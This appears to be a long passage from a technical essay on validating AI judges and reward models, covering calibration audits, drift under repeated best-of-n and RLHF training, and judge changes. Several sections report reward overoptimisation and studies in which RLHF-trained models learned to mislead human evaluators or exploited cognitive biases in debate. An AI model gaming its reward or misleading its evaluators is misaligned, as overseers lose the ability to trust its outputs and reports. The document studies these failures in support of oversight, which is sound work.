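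A model can also learn its own measure of distance. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small reward model that compares two answers and reports how unfamiliar the pair is. Their method uses continuous features, but it is easier to follow if we imagine that every pair belongs to one of several kinds. The uncertainty for a pair of kind $k$ is then

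$$u_k = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\lambda}{\tau + \sum_{i \in k} p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs of that kind, $p_i$ is the model's probability that the first answer in pair $i$ is better, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. If both constants are 1 and every $p_i$ is 0.5, the uncertainty is 1.41 for a kind that never appeared in training and 1.02 for a kind with 100 training pairs. The human verdicts on those pairs don't appear in the formula. It therefore measures how much relevant data the model had, and not whether the model learned the right answer from it.

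Xu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about unfamiliar pairs from uncertainty that arises when people disagree. A stronger judge can't do much to resolve disagreement, but it may do better on unfamiliar pairs. They therefore sent the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model, and let the small model decide the rest.

They tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark of 11,943 comparisons designed to expose reward models that favor style over content. The small model alone was right 68.0% of the time, and R1 alone 88.1%. When R1 judged the 44% of pairs with the highest uncertainty and the small model judged the rest, accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were sent to R1 at random. So unfamiliarity helps to find errors, but many remain undetected. Even if all of R1's errors were among the pairs it received, the small model must have been wrong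 on at least one in nine of the pairs it kept.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A town can also have several judges score the same plan and treat a wide spread in the scores as a warning. Judges trained on different random samples of the same verdicts should agree where the data determine the answer, but may diverge otherwise. This is an easy way to approximate the agreement set, using a few judges in place of all the candidate rules.

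The spread can be meaningless if the judges learned from comparisons. For example, one reward model might score two flood plans at 3 and 5, while another scores them at 103 and 105. Both models rate the second plan 2 points higher, but their scores for each plan differ by 100 points. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't rule this out, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Xu and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty on pairs of responses, because the difference between two scores doesn't depend on the constant. A judge trained on accept-or-reject verdicts or absolute ratings doesn't have this problem.

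Distance from the training data and disagreement among reward models may also rank two models in opposite orders. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data, each with a different penalty for straying from the original model. They then trained each version further on maths questions, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. The version with the strongest penalty wrote answers closer to the center of the reward models' training data than the version with the weakest (an average cosine distance of about 0.163 versus 0.175), but the reward models disagreed more about its answers (an average standard deviation of 2.09 versus 1.80).

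Sahoo and colleagues compared only three settings, and three numbers fall into a particular order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlations they report are weak evidence. They also measured distance before the further training but report disagreement as a result of it, and the answers may have changed in between. In their conclusion, they attribute the disagreement to answers that left the training distribution, which contradicts their distance measurements.

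The reward models were trained on comparisons, which leave an arbitrary constant in each model's scores. Sahoo and colleagues measured the spread of those scores on single answers, so the constants could have inflated all three figures. They probably don't explain the increase, because the same reward models scored all three versions on the same questions.

An answer near the center of the checked plans could still be hard to judge. If half the checked plans are levees and half are wetlands, the center lies between the two groups, where there may be no checked plans. Measuring distance to the nearest checked plans avoids this problem.

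### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges can agree on a wrong answer, which is a more serious problem than disagreement because disagreement is at least visible. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 rubric judgments with human labels from nine sets, seven of which mostly used graded scales.

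Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of those seven. Three language models from different companies then gave 252 usable verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors would produce about 50% repeats, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. The pattern persisted with more reasoning effort and with each company's more expensive model.

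Some of these errors may reflect disputable labels. In the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items where Jev made a confident error. But on all seven graded sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. For example, people gave essays by language learners one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each did so at most 4.2% of the time. A flood panel could have unwritten conventions too, and every judge that reads the same instructions would miss them.

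Agreement among judges is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10% of plans. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong only about 0.14% of the time. If half of each judge's errors come from a flaw that all three share, it is wrong nearly 6% of the time. So the town has good reason to call in the panel when the judges disagree, but only weak reason to skip the panel when they agree.

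### Confidence and abstention

A single judge can also report its confidence in each verdict and abstain when that confidence is low, which is called selective judging. The town uses the checked plans to choose a confidence threshold, lets the judge decide plans above it, and sends the rest to the panel. If 700 of the 1,000 checked plans are above the threshold and the judge is wrong about two of them, the error rate among plans above the threshold is below about 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

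That figure holds if the town fixes the threshold in advance, but not if it tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result. The town can instead start with the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step, keeping the last one before the upper limit on the error rate first exceeds the target. Rao and Callison-Burch mention an existing method, Trust or Escalate, that uses a calibration set to choose such a threshold and guarantee agreement with people.

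Conformal prediction decides when to abstain in a slightly different way. For each checked plan, the town records the probability that the judge gave to the panel's verdict. If the tenth-lowest of these 1,000 probabilities is 0.2, then for a new plan the town keeps every verdict to which the judge gives a probability of at least 0.2. If only "accept" or only "reject" remains, the town uses that verdict, and if both remain, the plan goes to the panel. The panel's verdict will be among those kept at least 99% of the time.

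The 99% is an average over all plans, including those for which both verdicts remain and the judge can't be wrong. If 80% of plans get a single verdict, up to 1.25% of those verdicts could be errors.

Like the distribution certificate, both guarantees cover only further draws from the validation distribution, not a new planner's plans. Neither makes the judge's confidence informative. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev was more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the Decider, the range was 60% to 78%. On the learner essays, the figures were 49% and 52%, so confidence was useless there. Rao and Callison-Burch could discover this only because they had human labels for the essays.

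The choice of fallback judge for unsure cases also matters. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending the decision models' less confident verdicts to a language model. When Jev decided first and the cheaper language models were the fallback, accuracy never exceeded the best single judge's by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. A second judge can't correct many of the first one's mistakes if it shares them. A human panel can correct these shared mistakes, at least when the goal is to predict what that panel would decide.

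Abstaining when the judge's confidence is low has another weakness when a planner searches for high scores. If a judge accepts a plan with probability 0.99, that number is both its score and its confidence. The planner's search for the highest score therefore favors the plans the judge accepts most confidently, and the plan it finds will pass any confidence threshold the town sets. Measures of distance and disagreement can still flag such a plan, unless the planner learns to optimize against them too.

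### Testing a whole planner

The town needs some human verdicts on a new planner's plans to learn how often its judge is wrong about them, because none of these signals measures that. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a way to keep the number of verdicts small. They start with trusted labels on a sample of the old planner's outputs and use them to convert the judge's scores into predictions of the trusted label.

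The conversion is the curve that fits the labels as closely as possible without ever falling as the judge's score rises. For instance, if plans with scores of 60, 70 and 80 have average panel ratings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the curve can't fall between 70 and 80. If there are equally many plans at each score, it assigns 0.65 to both 70 and 80. This averaging keeps the overall mean correct. Landesberg and Narayan also let the conversion depend on the length of the response, because judges often favor long answers regardless of quality.

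Call the converted score $f$ and the trusted label $Y$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. To evaluate a new planner $Q$, the town draws fresh plans from it, has the judge score them and averages $f$. The error in that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[Y - f].$$

The difference $Y - f$ is called the residual. The converted scores give the right average for the new planner exactly when its mean residual is zero. The town can test this with a transport audit, which means getting trusted labels for a small random sample of the new plans. If the planner passes, the town keeps using the conversion. If it fails, the town either fits a new conversion with labels from the new planner or stops reporting the planner's absolute quality.

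Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using five "policies" (language models with particular instructions). The policies wrote the same kinds of answers as in Landesberg's best-of-four experiment, including deliberately unhelpful ones. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the conversion on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, and the larger Llama model all passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, so the converted scores overrated it by 31 points out of 100. Its corrected score was still clearly the lowest, and the ranking of the policies didn't change.

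The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, so the benchmark shows how well a cheap model's scores can substitute for an expensive model's. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the auditor has chosen labels that reflect what people value. If GPT-5 and the cheap judge overrate the same answers, the residuals would not reveal the error and the audit would pass.

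The benchmark clearly showed that uncalibrated scores are unsafe for estimating averages. Over 50 repetitions, nominal 95% confidence intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained GPT-5's average. Intervals that used the converted scores and allowed for the uncertainty in fitting the conversion contained it about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

A shift of 0.31 is also very easy to detect. A separate experiment used programming tasks, with unit tests to show whether the code worked, and found a subtler shift. The mean residual was −0.065 when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs. Landesberg and Narayan advise against letting a model judge its own output without an audit.

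### When a better planner fails the audit

A new planner can fail the audit even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of acceptable plans and 30% of unacceptable ones, and the conversion is fitted on a planner whose plans are acceptable half the time. An accepted plan is then acceptable with probability 0.76, and a rejected one with probability 0.07. If 80% of a new planner's plans are acceptable, the judge, with the same error rates, accepts 82% of them, and the converted scores average about 64%. The new planner fails the audit with a mean residual of +0.16 because its plans are acceptable more often than those used to fit the conversion.

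The earlier correction for sensitivity and specificity would get this case right. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the difference on pairs of chatbot answers. They fitted the conversion on data in which 30% of labels favored the first answer, then applied it to data in which about half did. The conversion's estimate was 14 points too low, while the earlier correction stayed within one point. When the proportions matched, the conversion was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the earlier correction.

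A town could therefore compute both estimates. If they differ a lot, either the mix of good and bad plans or the judge's error rates have changed, and the audit sample can show which.

### Coverage and reuse of old verdicts

Evaluating a new planner would take even less work if one drew no plans from it and instead gave more weight to the old plans it would have been likely to write. Landesberg and Narayan test whether this can work. For each answer, they compute how improbable its words are, on average, under the new policy (here, the new planner). They set a cutoff so that 90% of the new policy's own answers fall below it, then measure what share of the old policy's answers also do. If that share is under 70%, they recommend against relying on the old data.

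It was 80% for the same model with a different seed, but only 19% to 49% for the three policies that really differed. In the benchmark, reweighting the old answers ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance, even after Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights.

The weights were also unreliable. They are density ratios, so they should all have equaled one for the same model with a different seed. Instead, they were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of old answers. The density-ratio bounds may therefore be hard to apply to long texts even when a developer can compute the probabilities.

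Low coverage doesn't mean the judge is wrong about the new plans. The larger Llama model passed the audit with the lowest coverage, 19%, while the unhelpful policy failed with 26%. Coverage shows whether old answers can replace new ones in a weighted average, while the audit tests whether the judge's scores still mean the same thing. A town with low coverage should draw fresh plans and have the panel read some of them.

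A score outside the range the panel has checked is a more direct warning, and spotting one also requires no human verdicts. If the highest-scoring checked plan got 92 and the new planner's plans get 97, the conversion gives those plans the same value as a 92, because it has no data above 92. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of scores outside the range as a sign of trouble.

### How many human verdicts an audit needs

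In an invented audit of a new flood planner, the panel rates each plan from 0 to 1. The residuals have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.25, and the town wants to notice if the judge's average is off by $\delta = 0.05$. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift, the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0625}{0.0025} = 196.$$

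Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. With this standard deviation, 50 verdicts are enough to detect a shift of about 0.10, and 200 are enough for about 0.05. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many verdicts, so 0.025 would take 784. A shift as large as the unhelpful policy's could be detected with about six.

The standard deviation matters just as much. If the panel only accepts or rejects plans and the judge predicts the panel's verdicts poorly, $\sigma$ might be 0.4, and the audit would need about 500 verdicts. The town should estimate $\sigma$ from its validation set before it decides how many verdicts to collect. Auditing several planners at once also increases the number needed for each. Landesberg and Narayan divided the 5% false-alarm rate among the four policies they tested, which here would raise the requirement from 196 verdicts to about 280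 per planner.

A small audit is easy to pass. With 20 verdicts, a planner whose true shift is 0.05 passes about 85% of the time. A developer who wants a good result therefore has a reason to collect as few verdicts as possible.

The town can remove that incentive by requiring evidence that the shift is small, such as a 90% confidence interval for the mean residual that lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. A planner with no shift would then need about 214 verdicts for an 80% chance of passing, hardly more than before, and collecting fewer would lower its chances. Either way, the result applies only to the planner that produced the sample, so a town that keeps training its planner has to repeat the audit.

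### Errors among the top-scoring plans

The audit tests an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the judge overrates the top-scoring tenth of plans by 0.18 and underrates the rest by 0.02, the mean residual is zero. On average, a town that picks one of this planner's plans at random gets the value the judge predicted, but a town that builds only plans from the top tenth gets 0.18 less than predicted.

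Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range. With 196 verdicts, each tenth has about 20, enough to detect a shift of roughly 0.16 before correcting for the town's ten tests.

This is still too coarse if the town searches hard. Suppose the judge overrates the top 1% of plans by 0.30 and is right on average about the others. The mean residual is then −0.003, and a random sample would need about 54,000 verdicts to detect it. A sample of 196 would contain only about two of the overrated plans. But if the town sends the panel the plans that the judge puts in the top 1%, as it could when bounding the error rate, about six verdicts are enough to detect the overrating.

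If the town always builds the plan the judge scores highest out of 100, the audit sample should consist of winners from separate batches of 100, as in the earlier batch test. Their mean residual shows how much the judge overrates the plans the town would build. Detecting an overrating of 0.05 takes 196 winners if their residuals have the same standard deviation as those in the ordinary audit. The judge then has to score 19,600 plans, but the panel reads no more than it did in the ordinary audit.

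The town may want to know both the planner's overall average and how accurate the judge is on the highest-scoring plans. It could split 196 verdicts evenly between the top 1% of plans and the rest, then weight the two groups at 1% and 99% when it computes the average. The 98 verdicts on the top plans would be enough to detect an overrating of about 0.07 among them. But the overall average would depend almost entirely on the other 98 verdicts, so the smallest overall shift the town could reliably detect would rise from 0.05 to 0.07.

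## What happens to the region when the planner is trained against the judge repeatedly?

An audit covers only the planner that produced the sample, but developers rarely stop after one round of training. They often start the next round with the planner from the last one. To keep the planner from changing too much at once, they limit its distance from a reference, which in some methods is the previous round's planner. Those methods lead to reference drift, in which each step looks small but the planner keeps moving further from the plans people checked.

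### Five rounds of best-of-4

We can calculate the drift exactly in an idealized case. Suppose that in each round the flood town's planner draws plans in groups of four, the judge picks the highest-scoring plan in each group, and training makes the planner reproduce these winners perfectly. The judge stays fixed and never gives two plans the same score.

Let $u$ be a fraction of the reference planner's plans, ranked from the lowest score up. A single plan from the reference planner falls within that fraction with probability $u$. The best of four falls within it only if all four do, which has probability $u^4$. In the second round the planner draws four plans from this new distribution, so the probability becomes $(u^4)^4 = u^{16}$. After $k$ rounds it is

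$$u^{4^k},$$

which is also the probability for a single best-of-$4^k$ selection from the reference planner. Five rounds therefore equal one best-of-1,024 selection, although the planner never drew more than four plans at a time.

The worst case is the same as before: the judge gives its highest scores to the 2% of plans that it misreads.

| Rounds | Equivalent single search | Chance of a misread plan, worst case | KL from the previous planner | KL from the reference planner |
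|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 8% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 28% | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| 3 | best of 64 | 73% | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| 4 | best of 256 | 99% | 0.64 | 4.55 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | nearly 100% | 0.64 | 5.93 |

After five steps, the planner is 5.9 nats from where it started, although the individual steps add up to only 3.2 nats. A developer who checks only the latest step sees 0.64 nats every time.

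The sum is too low because KL divergence averages the log density ratio over the newer planner's plans. The first round makes the top-scoring plans almost four times as likely, but the planner still writes many ordinary plans, so the average is only 0.64. By the fifth round it writes almost only top-scoring plans, and the first round's log ratio, averaged over those plans, is 1.38. The five rounds contribute 1.38, 1.37, 1.34, 1.20 and 0.64 nats, which add up to 5.93. Each further round adds about 1.39 nats to the distance from the reference planner, although its own KL divergence is still 0.64.

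The gap can be much larger when every round favors the same rare plan. In the earlier example, training raised one plan from once in a million to 10% of the planner's output, which moved the planner 1.06 nats. A second round can raise that plan from 10% to 70% by moving the planner another 1.03 nats. The planner is then 9.1 nats from the reference planner, so a limit of about one nat per round is a poor guide to the total distance after only two rounds.

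Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty compounds in a similar way. Suppose each round finds the planner that maximizes the average score $s(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current reference. By a standard result, that planner writes each plan with probability proportional to its probability under the reference times $e^{s(x)/\beta}$. If it then becomes the next reference, the same factor comes in again, and after $k$ rounds

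$$Q_k(x) \propto P(x)\, e^{k\,s(x)/\beta}.$$

A single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$ would produce the same result. After five rounds, the effective penalty is a fifth of what it was, although the town hasn't changed the setting.

### Anchoring, drifting or checking again

The town can avoid this by anchoring every round to the original reference planner. With best-of-4, it would always draw its four plans from that planner, and the worst case would stay at 8%. But with a fixed judge, the second round would then produce the same planner as the first, so repeating the training would be pointless. Anchoring also rules out plans that the reference planner would hardly ever write, including excellent ones.

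If the town lets the reference move and collects no new verdicts, it can go further, and this sometimes improves the results. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment and compared the model's summaries with reference summaries. The model's summaries won 59.6% of the comparisons with ordinary training, and 67.5% when the KL reference moved between stages but the trained reward model stayed the same.

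So the original penalty was probably stricter than it needed to be. Weakening the penalty also helped, up to a point, which is consistent with the formula above. However, the comparison comes from a single training run, and Ackermann and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they had the larger model. A town that has only its fixed judge would see scores rise whether or not the plans were getting better.

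The town can also update the reference planner each round and have the panel check a new sample of plans before the round begins. Suppose the town will accept at most a 10% chance, in the worst case, that the judge misreads a plan. For one round of best-of-4, the judge's error rate on plans from the planner that starts the round must then be below about 2.6%. If the panel checks 114 of those plans and finds no errors, the town can be 95% confident that the error rate is below this limit. To cover all five rounds with one validation at the start, the error rate on the original reference planner's plans would have to be below about 0.01%, and showing that takes about 29,000 error-free plans. Checking before each of the five rounds takes 570 error-free plans in total, or about 875 for 95% confidence in all five checks together.

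Checking in stages takes far fewer verdicts because each sample comes from the planner that is about to change, so the plans that matter are no longer rare in it. But the verdicts measure the judge's errors without removing them. If the panel finds that the judge misreads 8% of the plans after the first round, the town has to stop there or improve the judge. Each round also produces a planner the panel hasn't checked, so the town needs one more sample before it uses the final planner.

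### What happens when developers retrain the reward model

Developers who collect new verdicts usually retrain the reward model on them as well, a process called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of it with small models. The planner had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold standard and replaced human labellers. In each round, the latest planner wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold-standard model labelled which answer it preferred.

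Over-optimization declined from round to round. In the first round, the gold-standard score fell below zero once the planner had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at large distances, as long as each round restarted from the base model. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold-standard scores also narrowed. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every method Wolf and colleagues used.

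They compared the full spread of the two models' scores as well as the averages. The spreads were closest when the planner's answers resembled those in the latest training data, and diverged again as its answers moved beyond that data. This happened in every round, though fastest in the first. New labels therefore seem to move and widen the region where the reward model works, but further training can still take the planner outside it.

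Old labels remained useful too. Reward models trained on labels from all rounds did better than those trained on the newest labels alone, or on a constant-size sample from all rounds. Part of the reason may be quantity, since by the fourth round the full collection is four times as large.

The most robust starting point for each round was the base model, trained against the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's planner, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold-standard score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while planners that restarted from the base model, with labels combined in the same way, improved every time. Starting from a blend of the previous round's first and last planners gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs didn't recover.

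Restarting throws away the progress of earlier rounds and limits how far the planner can get. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the blend might catch up after more rounds, and it did better with a larger reward model. Still, the results suggest that new verdicts and anchoring work best together. New verdicts improve the reward model, but they don't undo the damage that an earlier reward model did to the planner.

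Only the first round resembles training against a fixed judge, and the gold-standard score collapsed in that round, so these results don't support using one. The labels also had none of the noise that a human panel would add.

Wolf and colleagues borrow the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that would stay the same if a developer retrained it on the output of a planner optimized against it. Repeated retraining converges to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in what the planner writes. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the scores can make a completely different plan the best one. Even a stable reward model could fit its own planner's output poorly, since it would only be the best fit available.

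### Reweighting old verdicts

Since new verdicts are expensive, Ackermann and colleagues try to make better use of the old ones. They start from the fact that a reward model is normally misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, so the best setting depends on which plans the developer fits the model to.

In an invented example, people's approval of a levee $h$ metres high is $10 - (h-3)^2$ points. They prefer higher levees up to 3 metres, beyond which they start to mind the lost view. The reward model can only fit a straight line. If the reference planner proposes heights spread evenly between 1 and 3 metres, the best-fitting line rises by 2 points per metre, so training pushes the planner towards higher levees. Once the trained planner proposes heights spread evenly between 3 and 5 metres, the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per metre,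 but the reward model still favours higher levees. More verdicts on the reference planner's levees would only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise.

Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data. Ackermann and colleagues show that the usual reward model is generally inconsistent after the planner's first update. A model that could represent the true curve wouldn't have this problem if it had enough data at every height.

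Their remedy is the density-ratio identity from the first section, applied to the training loss instead of the error rate. Their data are comparisons between two answers, so each old verdict on a pair $(x, x')$ gets a weight that is a product of two density ratios:

$$w(x,x') = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \cdot \frac{Q(x')}{P(x')}$$

As the amount of old data grows, the reweighted fit approaches the best reward model for the current planner. It requires the probability of each old answer under the old and current planners, but no new verdicts.

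Now suppose that 5% of the reference planner's levees are spread evenly between 3 and 5 metres high, and the rest are lower. The line from an ordinary fit still rises by about 1.1 points per metre. If the new planner proposes only these higher levees, reweighting gives each of their verdicts a weight of 20 and all the others a weight of zero, and the line correctly slopes down.

Of 1,000 checked levees, however, only about 50 are that high, and the whole fit depends on them. With 1,000 comparisons the problem is worse, because only two or three would be between two high levees, and each of those comparisons would have a weight of 400. If the panel never saw a high levee, there is nothing to reweight. Language models give every text some probability, so the mathematical condition for reweighting holds, but a plan that the reference planner writes once in a billion times won't be among 1,000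 checked plans.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. The sampling part of this bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes a hundred times as many comparisons. After five rounds of best-of-4, the largest weight is 1,024 for a single plan and over a million for a pair of plans.

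In practice, they had to make the weights nearly equal. They capped the density ratio at 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001, so no comparison counted more than about 0.2% extra. A comparison that had become a million times less likely still counted about 99% as much as before. The language-model experiments therefore provide little evidence about full reweighting. They used full reweighting only in a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions, where the starting planner's choices were already spread across the whole space.

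Over three training runs on the summarization task, the complete method averaged a 73.6% win rate, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. But in the one run that separated the method's components, moving the KL reference accounted for 7.9 points of a 12.1-point gain, which leaves about 4 for the reweighted reward model. These results are encouraging for training in stages, but they are much weaker evidence that old verdicts can replace new ones.

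### When the judge itself changes

A changed judge counts as a new, unvalidated one, even if the planner stays the same. A provider can update the model behind a judge without notice, and the town can't tell from the scores alone whether the judge or the plans changed, because either can move the average. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed set of items with frozen human labels that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. New plans can't affect these scores, so if the gap between the scores and the labels shifts, the judge must have changed. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and gave a false alarm in two of 60 runs without a change. With 50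 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs. Steady anchor scores don't show that the judge scores a new planner's plans correctly, since the anchor set contains none of them. Li acknowledges that the labels can also go out of date if people's standards change.

### When a validation expires

Repeating the validation on fixed dates would be the simplest rule, but the plans can change between dates. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied a judge that scored chatbot conversations from online shops. They kept the underlying model fixed and periodically rewrote its prompt to match human scores. Partway through each stream of 500 turns, they abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring conversations. The rewritten prompts' advantage over the original prompt then shrank in all 12 set-ups. In one set-up, the median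 error with the rewritten prompts went from 54% lower than with the original prompt to 8% higher. Later rewrites restored the advantage, but mostly only in part.

In a small follow-up, Kleinkop and colleagues rewrote the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when they rewrote it on the fixed schedule. This method took more rewrites and needed an immediate human score for every turn, which a town could never provide. A town could still have its panel check a few current plans at random.

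For a planner in continued training, a validation should expire as soon as one of these things happens:

- Someone changes the judge, including its prompt, or retrains it on new verdicts.
- The largest density ratio, measured from the validation distribution, exceeds the tolerated error rate divided by the upper confidence limit on the validated one. Ratios from successive rounds multiply.
- The developer can no longer put any limit on that ratio, which is the usual situation after reinforcement learning.
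- Spot checks on current plans show an error rate above the tolerated one, or people's standards have changed since the panel gave its verdicts.

The judge can be validated again on a new sample of the panel's verdicts on the current planner's plans, as long as the panel can still assess them. That planner's output then becomes the validation distribution, and the density ratio returns to 1. A transport audit can renew the judge's calibration for averages in the same way.

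The flood town's upper confidence limit is 3.1%. If the town tolerates an error rate of 10%, the ratio can be at most about 3.2, and one round of best-of-4 exceeds that by raising it to 4. If the town tolerates 20%, the ratio can reach about 6.5, so the validation would hold for the first round and stop holding during the second.

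## Can a verdict be validated when evaluators cannot assess the outcome?

Every way of renewing a validation depends on a panel that can read the current planner's plans and decide whether it approves of them. It is reasonable to assume a panel can do this for levees, but doubtful for the invented plan to move the whole town uphill. If the town adds this plan to its validation set, the panel will still label it "accept" or "reject", because the form allows only those two answers. The new label extends the validated region only if it carries information about what people would approve of after careful reflection.

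It might not, for any of five reasons:

- The panel lacks time or information. It has one afternoon, and the survey that shows whether the hillside is stable runs to 400 pages.
- The plan's presentation misleads the panel. The drawings show a river view from every new house, and the landslide risk appears once, in an appendix.
- The panel can't foresee the consequences. No survey shows whether the shops will follow the residents uphill or young families will leave.
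- The panel's members have no settled attitude to the outcome. They understand what the new town would be like but have never considered how much safety they would trade for living by the river.
- The target is what they would think after idealized reflection, and they have reflected for an afternoon.

The hillside's stability and the shops' future are matters of fact, so someone with better information could in principle catch the panel's mistake. But nobody has better information about an attitude the residents haven't formed.

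### Misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on misleading presentation. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about a long story and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known answers. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. People accepted 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% after. For wrong answers about stories, acceptance rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

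These figures are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code cut the stories short. GPT-4o judged that more than 85% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. When they used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would recognize the repaired model's wrong answers. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

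The original result may therefore describe what happens when neither the planner nor the reward model can determine what is true. That is a flaw in a reading test, but it could easily be the normal situation for the resettlement plan, because nobody knows yet whether the shops will follow.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read a debate between two language models about a detective mystery and named the culprit. Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side's speeches in one of four styles meant to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. The rewritten side gained 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) across debates where it accused the real culprit and debates where it accused an innocent suspect. The estimated effect of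 each style was between 7 and 11 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

The experiment included only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so 8.6 points overstates the effect of an arbitrary change in style. However, a planner that trains against a language-model judge selects its style in much the same way, and the experiment suggests that a style that sways the judge can also sway people. If the river views mislead both the panel and the judge, a transport audit won't reveal the error.

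### Answers without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should find out whether human ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They place ratings on a spectrum by how much information they carry about the person's values. Non-attitudes carry none; "constructed preferences", assembled on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, carry some; and genuine preferences carry the most. Ratings can also be artefacts of the measurement, as when a rater misreads the task.

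One proposal is to test whether a preference is genuine by asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking about other items that involve the same value. Genuine preferences should mostly stay the same across these tests. The tests can't detect people who consistently interpret the question differently from the developer. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

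Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. In one, they found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because they selected the 44 cases for inconsistency, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

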